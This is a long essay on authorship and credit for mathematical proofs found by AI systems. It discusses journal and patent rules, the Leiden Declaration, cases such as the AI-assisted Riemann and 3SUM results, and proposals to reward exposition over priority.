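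Much of this is hard to publish. Training data can include copyrighted books and other users' conversations, and a company's choice of data is one of its most valuable secrets. Prompts can reveal how a company organises its agents, or contain a colleague's unpublished idea. Researchers may also prefer not to disclose their use of AI. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that if colleagues value a theorem less because AI helped to prove it, and can't detect undisclosed help, they will penalise honest authors and reward those who hide it.

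A company could instead let a few outsiders inspect the records in confidence. OpenAI says it offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster all its Navier–Stokes prompts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how it is letting four organisations examine its models' alignment and safeguards, under rules that include a secure workplace on its premises. Nobody seems to have tried this for a dispute over credit, but a similar team could search the training data for a disputed draft and report only whether it was there.

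Companies could also make their logs harder to alter unnoticed. On the day of a discovery, a company could publish a short code called a hash, calculated from its logs. Anyone with the files can calculate the hash, and it changes if a single character in them does. It wouldn't reveal what was in the logs, but an inspector could use it later to confirm that nobody had edited them since. It wouldn't prove that the company had logged everything, so the inspector would still have to look for gaps.

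## Who may be named as the author when an AI system did most of the work?

Even with a complete record of how an AI system found a proof, someone would have to decide whose names go on the paper. Journals had to make rules about this in early 2023, after several researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author. The main journals all refused to accept AI systems as authors.

### What journals require of an author

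The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has the best-known rules on authorship. Every author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted or critically revised the paper, and approved the final version, and must agree to be accountable for the work. A language model can plausibly do the first two, but the ICMJE excludes it because it can't take responsibility for whether the work is accurate and honest.

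Other bodies give much the same reason, but what they ask of people who use AI varies a little.

| Body | What it asks of authors who use AI |
|---|---|
| ICMJE | Disclose the use when submitting the paper, and describe it in the paper |
| Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) | Name the tool, explain how they used it, and answer for whatever it produced |
| *Nature* | Describe the use in the methods section |
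| *Science* | Disclose the tool, its version and the prompts |
| arXiv, where most mathematicians post their papers | Report any significant use, and answer for the whole paper |

COPE adds that software isn't a legal person, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a licence for the paper. *Science* was the strictest at first, banning AI-generated text altogether, but later in 2023 it dropped that rule and kept only the ban on AI authors.

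The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, has unusually specific criteria for authorship. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, quotes them in *Quick clarification on authorship* (2026). Authors must be identifiable human beings who made a substantial intellectual contribution and take full responsibility for all the content. The ACM accepts pen names if it knows who is behind them, but it doesn't accept collective authors. A paper therefore couldn't list either "OpenAI" or "Claude" as its author.

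Answering for a paper means explaining it when colleagues ask, and correcting or withdrawing it if it is wrong. A model can explain a proof, sometimes very well, but it faces no consequences if the explanation is false, whereas a person can lose a reputation or a job. The company may also have retired the model by the time anybody asks. Human authors can't always answer for a whole paper either. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, few of whom could have checked all of it. ICMJE allows for this by expecting authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part.

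### Patents ask a different question

US patent law also accepts only people as inventors, but for another reason. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that Stephen Thaler couldn't name his AI system DABUS as an inventor, because the law defines an inventor as an individual, which the court took to mean a human being.

In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office said that a person who used AI counted as an inventor only if they had contributed significantly to the invention, which is the test for joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a database, and asks only whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite and complete idea of it. If nobody did, the invention has no inventor and can't be validly patented.

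Journals mainly require an author to take responsibility for the work, while the patent office requires an inventor to have thought of it. Someone who takes an AI system's finished idea, checks it, improves the argument and writes it up can be an author under the journals' rules, but by the patent office's standard could be an inventor only of the improvements. Patent law also separates inventing from owning, so when an employee is the inventor, the company usually owns the patent. Papers have no such division, which is one reason people argue over whether a company may be named as an author.

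### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians set out their own position in June 2026 in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a September 2025 workshop in Leiden with about 60 participants. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then convened a working group of 16, which included Harris and the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame. Ochigame told Gizmodo that the group debated every point and published only when all members agreed.

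The Declaration has 23 recommendations. Several of those for individual mathematicians concern credit:

- Authors should include a section that discloses their tools and computing resources. This covers proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models.
- Human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of a paper, and for whether its citations are complete and accurate.
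- "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community", and authors should not give either to automated systems.
- Because AI tools are known to be bad at attributing ideas, people who use them have to make an extra effort to find the sources. If they can't, they should admit it in the paper.

The working group also wanted professional societies to develop authorship rules and to consider requiring that a person describe the central argument of any machine-produced proof.

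The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Declaration. Terence Tao called it "an excellent starting point" in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, and The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* lists the Fields medallist Peter Scholze as a signer. Harris's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026) reports that more than 3,300 people had endorsed the Declaration by about the end of July. None of them gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation. Timothy Gowers had not signed, nor had Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, and both objected to the passage that reserves authorship for humans.

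That passage gives the credit to humans but doesn't specify which ones. The next sentence mentions "the collective human labor behind a result", which suggests everyone whose work the model drew on. But thousands of people can't sign a paper, most of them wouldn't know it existed, and none of them could answer for it. In practice, the people who ran the model or wrote up its proof will be named, so the credit owed to everyone else depends on how well the named authors search for sources.

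### Alpöge and the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a note under his own name. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note. Alpöge wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof", but added that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

He said he had been trying to combine two different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a matching situation in the real problem. After that, he said, most of the surprises came from Claude. The example he gave builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a new proof of a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. To show that a curve doesn't have too many points, Stepanov constructed a function of degree *d* that has a zero at every point, and made each zero count *m*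 times by making the function's derivatives vanish there too. A function of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so the curve has at most *d*/*m* points, and the repeats make this bound sharp.

Nobody knew how to get repeated zeros for the ordinary prime numbers, because that would require something like differentiating whole numbers. The proof imitates the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that a weighted count of the primes up to *X* would need a chain of length √*X*, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

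By Alpöge's own account, he chose the direction and Claude supplied at least one of the decisive ideas. That easily meets ICMJE's first requirement for authorship. Accountability is harder to establish because nobody has read the whole proof. On the day he announced it, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for such a document, or even to understand it. The association thought that the way companies produce proofs "seems designed to excuse humans from responsibility for scientific work".

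The association also wrote that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities resolved that doubt almost immediately by checking the proof, but the association's point about responsibility still holds. Because Alpöge's name is on the announcement, a specialist who notices a missing reference knows to write to him, and he could add it. However, he may have been no better placed than anyone else to notice that it was missing.

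Other people have already changed the byline when citing or describing the work. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* lists the announcement under Alpöge's name alone. Mowshowitz's title puts Claude first. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) credits the proof to Anthropic in its headline. The Clay Institute must also decide whom to credit, because it has a prize to award. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

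### Alman, Vassilevska Williams and a proof they didn't find

In October 2026, Josh Alman of Columbia and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT signed *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a paper about an algorithm that neither of them had discovered. The algorithm solves 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, in about *n*^1.9992 steps. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and many computer scientists had assumed that no method could do substantially better. For a billion numbers, the new algorithm saves less than 2 per cent of the steps if you ignore constant factors, so the interest is entirely theoretical. The same algorithm speeds up the calculation of shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

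Vassilevska Williams and her co-author state on their paper's first page that Claude "discovered the algorithm", that they then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it, and that they take full responsibility for the paper. Vassilevska Williams was blunter a week later. Asked whether they had come up with the original proof, she said no, and explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced it and the company had asked the two of them to look at it. The proof included reinventions of things that could have been cited, used more algebra than necessary, and lacked many citations. They fixed these problems, replaced a method that relied on random choices with one that didn't, and also solved a potentially harder problem.

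Her account also makes it less clear that Claude discovered the algorithm. The idea is to take a fast method of multiplying matrices and skip every operation that contributes only to entries nobody needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this with other multiplication methods, without success, and her doctoral student Shyan Akmal had written up some of the failed attempts in 2023. Claude made the idea work with a method from 1982.

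Vassilevska Williams tested how much those notes helped. She gave them to two publicly available Claude models, along with the 1982 paper and a paper stating some related conjectures, and asked the models to disprove the conjectures. Both succeeded, in about 20 and 27 minutes, and a further prompt got each of them most of the way to the 3SUM result. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts. She ran the test with the notes only once per model, and she already knew which old paper to attach, which is a large hint. Still, the test is good evidence that the unpublished idea was most of what a weaker model lacked. The internal model presumably reached the same idea independently, since there is no sign that it had seen the notes.

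Akmal had part of the idea years earlier, but he isn't an author of the paper. The usual rules would not make him one, because he didn't work on this proof or write it up. They do allow Alman and Vassilevska Williams to be named as authors, because they added results of their own and take responsibility for the whole paper. Some colleagues were still upset that Anthropic had approached only these two, since a company that decides which experts see a proof first is also deciding who can become its author. OpenAI had offered Buckmaster something similar for the Navier–Stokes result, and he turned it down.

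The disclosure on the first page is clear, but reference lists don't include it. The reference list of *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) gives just the two human names and the title. Someone who reads only that will assume that Alman and Vassilevska Williams found the algorithm, although they took care to say they didn't.

### When only a company signs

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript avoids this problem by naming no individuals. In August, the company had already defended leaving human authors off Astra's proofs, while its staff took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Harris quotes someone who helped write the Leiden Declaration and thought it "very clever and extremely political" of the staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

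It is a little unfair to criticize OpenAI for not listing people as authors, since it would be worse if they had signed proofs they hadn't found. But the company still gets credit, because readers who admire the model also admire OpenAI.

It is also unclear what a company's responsibility means in practice. A company has more money than a professor, keeps the logs, and can pay people to correct mistakes, but a reader doesn't know which employee checked a given page, or whether any did. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) examined the papers in which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Anthropic's paper, other instances of the models that wrote its Lean proof had reviewed the proof. Anthropic acknowledged in an appendix that no person was known to have checked that the formal theorem matched the printed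 one. OpenAI's Lean proof covered a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its manuscript, and OpenAI named nobody who had compared the two.

Neither gap puts the result in doubt, because the slower algorithm also refutes the hypothesis. Volunteers have also read both formal statements. But a named author would normally be responsible for comparing a Lean theorem with the sentence in the paper. The three academics who examined OpenAI's proof did not accept that responsibility, and warned that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim".

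### Could the AI system be the author?

Gowers thinks an AI system could eventually be named as the author. He imagines one that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalises its solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them. In that case, he argues, no human would have anything to take credit or responsibility for. He and Hales both say an AI system is already the legitimate author of one result, a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

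Harris replies that no fact about the world will settle who counts as an author. Authorship is a convention, so a community has to decide how to use it, and in that sense the decision is political. He thinks an author must intend to be one. He writes that if a huge pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he points out that courts spent decades dividing the blame for the Bhopal gas disaster, and nobody suggested blaming the tank that leaked.

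The blocks are a weak comparison, because they would spell out one proof by chance and never another, while Claude has produced many proofs and can answer questions about them. The tank is a better comparison, because punishing software achieves nothing. Harris helped write the Declaration, so he isn't neutral, but he admits that his analysis won't decide the matter.

A reader of Harris's blog proposed a compromise. The ACM already holds every human author responsible for the whole paper, so it could let an AI system be a co-author without making it responsible for anything. The system's part would then be recorded in the author list, where people look for it, and its name would be kept in reference lists. But readers could no longer assume that every listed author is responsible for the paper. Every citation would also advertise a product, unlike citations of Zeilberger's Shalosh B. Ekhad.

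### Could a result have no author?

Particle physicists already define authorship broadly. Harris draws on the historian Peter Galison's study of their collaborations, in which Galison quotes the physicist Alan Thorndike, who wrote in 1967 that the experimenter was "not one person, but a composite". In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford decided that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of every physics paper, and that the engineers would also be authors of the first one. The team settled this policy years before it had any measurements, when nobody knew which result would be famous. A team at Fermilab required 12 hours of work a week for authorship.

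Mathematicians could publish an AI system's proof without an author, with a list of who did what. Anthropic nearly gave such a list in its account of an August 2026 result on the Riemann zeta function. Claude wrote up the findings as a paper, Alpöge and Ralph Furman examined them, and Claude and Eric Easley produced the Lean version. Such a list is more informative than a byline, but someone still has to agree to handle complaints about the proof.

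### Comparing the options

If the choice is political, it makes sense to compare what each option would do.

| Who is named | Who gains | Who answers for errors | Who must cite the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | The people who sign, even if a model had the main idea | The same people | The same people |
| The company | The company, and its staff only indirectly | The company, but nobody in particular | The company |
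| The AI system | The company that sells it | Nobody, unless a person also signs | Nobody, unless a person also signs |
| Nobody | No one directly | Whoever looks after the file, if anyone does | Whoever looks after the file, if anyone does |

The last column matters most to the people whose earlier work a proof uses, and even a named person may fail to credit them. Huiberts's *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* describes a program for solving optimisation problems that Marcin Polkowski built with AI and advertised as "written from scratch". A developer of a rival program noticed that parts of the code came from two existing solvers, and Claude's comments in the code showed that it had used them as a direct reference. The announcement did not name these sources, although everyone knew whose program it was.

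Huiberts also thinks that most AI disclosures in mathematics are too short. A sentence like "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1" credits the tool without explaining the method. She wants a methods section about a page long, as other sciences have.

The best argument for allowing only people to be named as authors is that a person can answer for errors and sources. The main weakness of this rule is that it can mislead readers about who had the idea. Alman and Vassilevska Williams addressed this on their first page, and journals could include the same information in the reference, for example by adding "algorithm found by Claude" after the title. Gowers's fully automatic proofs are a harder case, because perhaps nobody understands them well enough to sign as an author. A company could then name an employee who answers for the release without claiming the discovery, much as some newspapers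 name an editor who is responsible for unsigned articles.

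## Should the first proof keep earning most of the credit?

Authorship rules determine whose name goes on a proof, but not how much credit the proof should bring. The priority rule gives a great deal of credit to whoever proves a result first, and much less to people who later explain the proof or find a better one. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, thought this was a mistake long before AI companies took an interest in mathematics.

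### How Thurston emptied a field

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston argued that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, and that their emphasis on "theorem-credits" holds them back. He compared mathematicians to a football team, where only one or two players score but nobody thinks the others wasted their time. In mathematics, too, a group often advances with a shared set of ideas, and someone in the group will almost inevitably prove the next theorem, though it is much harder to predict who.

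His best evidence came from his own career. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers like the pages of a book. He quickly proved some dramatic theorems, including one that determines which spaces can be sliced this way. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to stay away. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

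Thurston thought mathematicians had stopped working on foliations because his papers assumed background that few readers had, and because little credit was left for anyone else. He thought the field still had interesting questions.

He then moved to three-dimensional spaces and worked differently. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have a standard geometry, which would imply the Poincaré conjecture. He proved this for a large class of spaces called Haken manifolds. But he put most of his effort into notes explaining how he thought about the subject, which he sent to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish his proofs. Other mathematicians found their own proofs, and the subject thrived. He correctly predicted that a proof of the full conjecture would probably not extend his own. Perelman proved it using Hamilton's Ricci flow.

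The two fields differed in more than Thurston's behaviour. The Poincaré conjecture would have drawn people to three-dimensional spaces anyway. Thurston also admitted that he had not needed more credit. A postdoc who held back a theorem to leave room for others might not get another job.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose 1993 article had provoked the essay, made a similar point in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*. They called Thurston "a mathematician of extraordinary power" but said he should be careful about generalising from his own experience. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending himself in it. Jaffe and Quinn had complained that he never fully published his proof about three-dimensional spaces. He described this as leaving room for others, but to them it looked like claiming a theorem without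 finishing the work.

Like foliations, the study of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, emptied after a success, as Calegari (2026) describes in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*. Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme to classify these groups in 1972 and announced in 1983 that it was complete, although one case took another two decades. Interest then cooled, even though plenty of good questions remained. OpenAI's October release could empty other fields in the same way. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found that it covered every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Calegari wants mathematicians to go back over such results and look for paths that were skipped, and wants departments to reward this work when they hire.

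### The theorem economy

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a system in which definitions earn nothing and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. He once wrote a preprint whose main innovation was a pair of definitions, but never submitted it to a journal. He then used one of the definitions in another paper to solve a well-known problem, and that paper made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the problem a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

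Another of Bessis's stories shows how claiming priority can stop useful work. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk. He had already left academia and hoped that some young mathematician would write up a proof. Later he realised that "by claiming the result, I had killed the incentive", since anyone who did the work would have been proving Bessis's theorem.

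Bessis also explains why the system lasted. Judging people by their theorems made hiring less arbitrary and left less room for nepotism. It also rewarded new concepts indirectly, because mathematicians could seldom solve a famous problem without inventing some. He argues that AI systems have broken this link by producing proofs that yield no useful concepts. This was more accurate when he wrote it in April 2026 than it is now. Sauer found deeply creative ideas in OpenAI's October solutions, although somebody still had to extract them from the manuscripts.

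In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and understanding its product. Institutions reward theorems because they can count them. AI is now making theorems much easier to produce, while mathematicians still have to do the laborious work of reading, repairing and teaching proofs. If he is right, the priority rule gives the largest reward for the part of the job that is losing value fastest. AI companies seem to need the other part. Collas reports that they got disappointing results from training models on published papers and had to pay mathematicians to write new material.

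In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao responds to the same concern by proposing that mathematicians give less credit for being first and more for exposition, for refereeing (which people now do largely without credit) and for working results into their final form. He divides problem solving into five stages: somebody finds a proof, checks it and explains it, then colleagues absorb it, and finally the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI speeds up the early stages much more than the later ones, so proofs that nobody has absorbed will pile up.

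He also suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. The Riemann proof would probably have failed this test in November, even though Lean had checked every line.

### The medallists' declaration and Gowers's reply

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a landmark because whoever did it had surely found new ideas that others could study. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also objected to rushed announcements that leave no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, which they said "raises severe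 attribution and plagiarism questions".

The declaration contains no specific rules about credit. The signers drafted it within about a week, and one of them, Tao, regretted that they hadn't had time to consult more widely. Not all of them were long-standing critics of AI; Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

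Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he accepts that people learn from problems they don't solve, and recalls an example from his childhood. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he noticed a pattern in the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64. Their differences are 7, 19 and 37, the differences between those are 12 and 18, and the difference between those is 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. Higher powers follow a similar pattern, and having found this for himself helped him when he later studied polynomials.

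He objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, and others, including Gowers, want to understand in order to solve problems. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong. (He discloses that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but says it has never paid him.)

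This is a fair objection to the declaration but a weaker one to Tao's proposal. Even someone who cares only about solving problems needs other people to explain the solutions, because the next solution will probably use ideas from earlier ones.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the standard for understanding has changed before. For example, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though no individual can fully absorb it. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together.

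### Does a proof have to be understood?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say that an argument nobody understands isn't a proof. They argue that a proof is special because in principle you can check it yourself without trusting anyone, so it has to be intelligible and people have to be able to share it. They want mathematicians to define proofs as arguments that also give people insight, and they think the AI proofs have not done so.

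Mathematicians who adopted this definition could keep the priority rule and still reward understanding. The race to prove the Riemann hypothesis would still be open, and the credit would go to whoever first explained why it is true. But that person would start with the advantage of knowing that the hypothesis is true and having 17 million lines of Lean to search for ideas. That is a large advantage, and it would be odd to give Alpöge and Claude no credit for providing it.

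*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) draws a better distinction, between certifying a fact and giving the community knowledge in the full sense. A proof that nobody can follow doesn't yet do the second. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made the actual proof important. On this view, certifying a theorem and making it understood are separate achievements, and different people can get credit for each.

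### The case for the priority rule

The priority rule is easy to apply. An editor can compare two dates in a minute, but has to read two explanations to decide which is better, and the answer may depend on the reader. When Thurston presented his work at a 1980 workshop, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture. For other parts, it was the other way round.

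Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, has tried to make explanations easier to judge. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he proposes academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, which answer the question "how would you think of that?" A proof can begin with a strange definition, but a motivated explanation must first show the problem that the definition solves, so a reader can ask where each new idea came from. Sanderson also suggests taking open problems of exposition as seriously as unsolved conjectures and counting good textbooks in hiring, as Alonso (2026) summarises in *Reseña de «If math is more than proof»*.

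Sanderson's question is useful, but he concedes that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". When judgments are uncertain, committees may fall back on reputation, which would strengthen the Matthew effect. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject, and said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without his Fields Medal.

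The rule also rewards people for taking risks, which is part of Strevens's defence of it. Suppose a mathematician can write a textbook chapter that is sure to earn her 2 units of credit, or attempt a problem she has a 10 per cent chance of solving. If the first proof earns 30 units, the attempt is worth 3 on average, and she should try it. If colleagues cut the reward to 15, the attempt is worth only 1.5, and she should write the chapter.

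But AI can have the same effect without any reform. If there is an even chance that a company will solve the problem before she does, the attempt is worth 1.5 even with the full reward. The priority rule would then no longer encourage her to take the risk, though it still would for problems that the companies ignore or their models can't solve.

Daniel Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, thinks it would be unwise to shift credit to exposition and building theories because AI systems are arguably still worse than people at them. His reason is that models improve much faster than universities change their rules. If models learn to write better textbooks than people do, credit for textbooks will have the same problem as credit for theorems. A better reason to reward explanation is that somebody has to understand the mathematics, and no machine can do that for people. That favours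 giving credit for teaching, talks and answering questions as well as for the written text.

### Reforms and how people could game them

A journal can promise to consider a paper even if a rival has just published the same result. *PLOS Biology* adopted such a policy in 2018, for papers that arrive within six months of the rival's. This would mainly help losing teams, and especially beginners, whose later work suffers most after a defeat. Hill and Stein's data suggest that it could matter a lot, since most of the losers' citation gap disappeared when both papers appeared in the same journal. (Losers who got into the same journal may also have had stronger papers.)

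The policy would be easy to abuse in mathematics. Someone could give a published proof to a language model, ask for a version that looks different, and claim to have found it independently. This might take only an afternoon, whereas in biology it would require faking an experiment. Journals would have to ask for dated drafts or records of AI sessions.

Prizes for the founders of a research programme would help people like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Hamilton won two such prizes, a Steele Prize in 2009 for his first paper on the Ricci flow and a share of the Shaw Prize in 2011. Both came after Perelman had shown how much the method could do, so they don't show that a committee can recognise a good programme before somebody finishes it. If such prizes became common, people might publish sweeping conjectures and wait for an AI system to prove them. Jaffe and Quinn had a similar worry when they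 criticised Thurston. A committee could guard against this by requiring founders to have proved substantial results of their own, as Hamilton, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had.

Published prompts and logs would help anybody who suspects that a company used their ideas. They would also show how selective an announcement was. Collas asks how many attempts lay behind OpenAI's ten successes in August. Companies have been slow to share such details. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof model solved three difficult competition problems in 2024, but Scientific American reports that the company took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. A company could also solve a problem in private, run the model again with tidier prompts, and publish only the second run. This would be harder to hide if companies had to register each attempt before it began, as medical researchers register clinical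 trials.

Requiring a literature search, as AGMAI recommended, would help lesser-known authors most. Tao imagines that journals could automatically flag papers with missing attributions, much as they now check for plagiarism. This might catch a paper that cites almost nothing, but Gupta and Pruthi found that automated detectors did badly at spotting borrowed ideas. Authors could also satisfy the requirement by citing hundreds of loosely related papers, which would make the one that mattered hard to find. Asking them for a few sentences on where each main idea came from would be better. Martin Hairer already does much of this. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he traces the sources of AI-assisted work, rewrites it in his own words and discloses any help that affected the mathematics. This reform looks like the best place to start, because it would take little effort and leave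 the priority rule in place.

Waiting periods would be much harder to arrange. A company might agree, for example, not to attempt a problem for a year after a researcher registers that they are working on it. This would help small teams, and doctoral students whose thesis problem could otherwise be solved overnight by someone else. It might also improve the work, since Hill and Stein found that structural biologists in the most competitive races rushed and did worse science. Astronomers normally get a similar year of exclusive access to the data they collect with the James Webb Space Telescope. But they have a claim to that data because they planned the observations, and a researcher has no similar claim to a conjecture.

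People could also register hundreds of problems to keep rivals away, so each person would need a limit of one or two. Everyone could see from the register which problems looked promising, and OpenAI says a rumour of that kind prompted its work on Navier–Stokes. An agreement between companies also wouldn't stop their customers from trying the same problems with public models.

A waiting period would also have to apply to attempting a proof as well as announcing it. If a company found a proof and kept it secret for a year, the student would spend that year on a problem that was already solved. Thurston thought the two worst things he could have done with his work on three-dimensional spaces were to keep his discoveries to himself and to present a theory that was beyond criticism but that nobody else could carry on.
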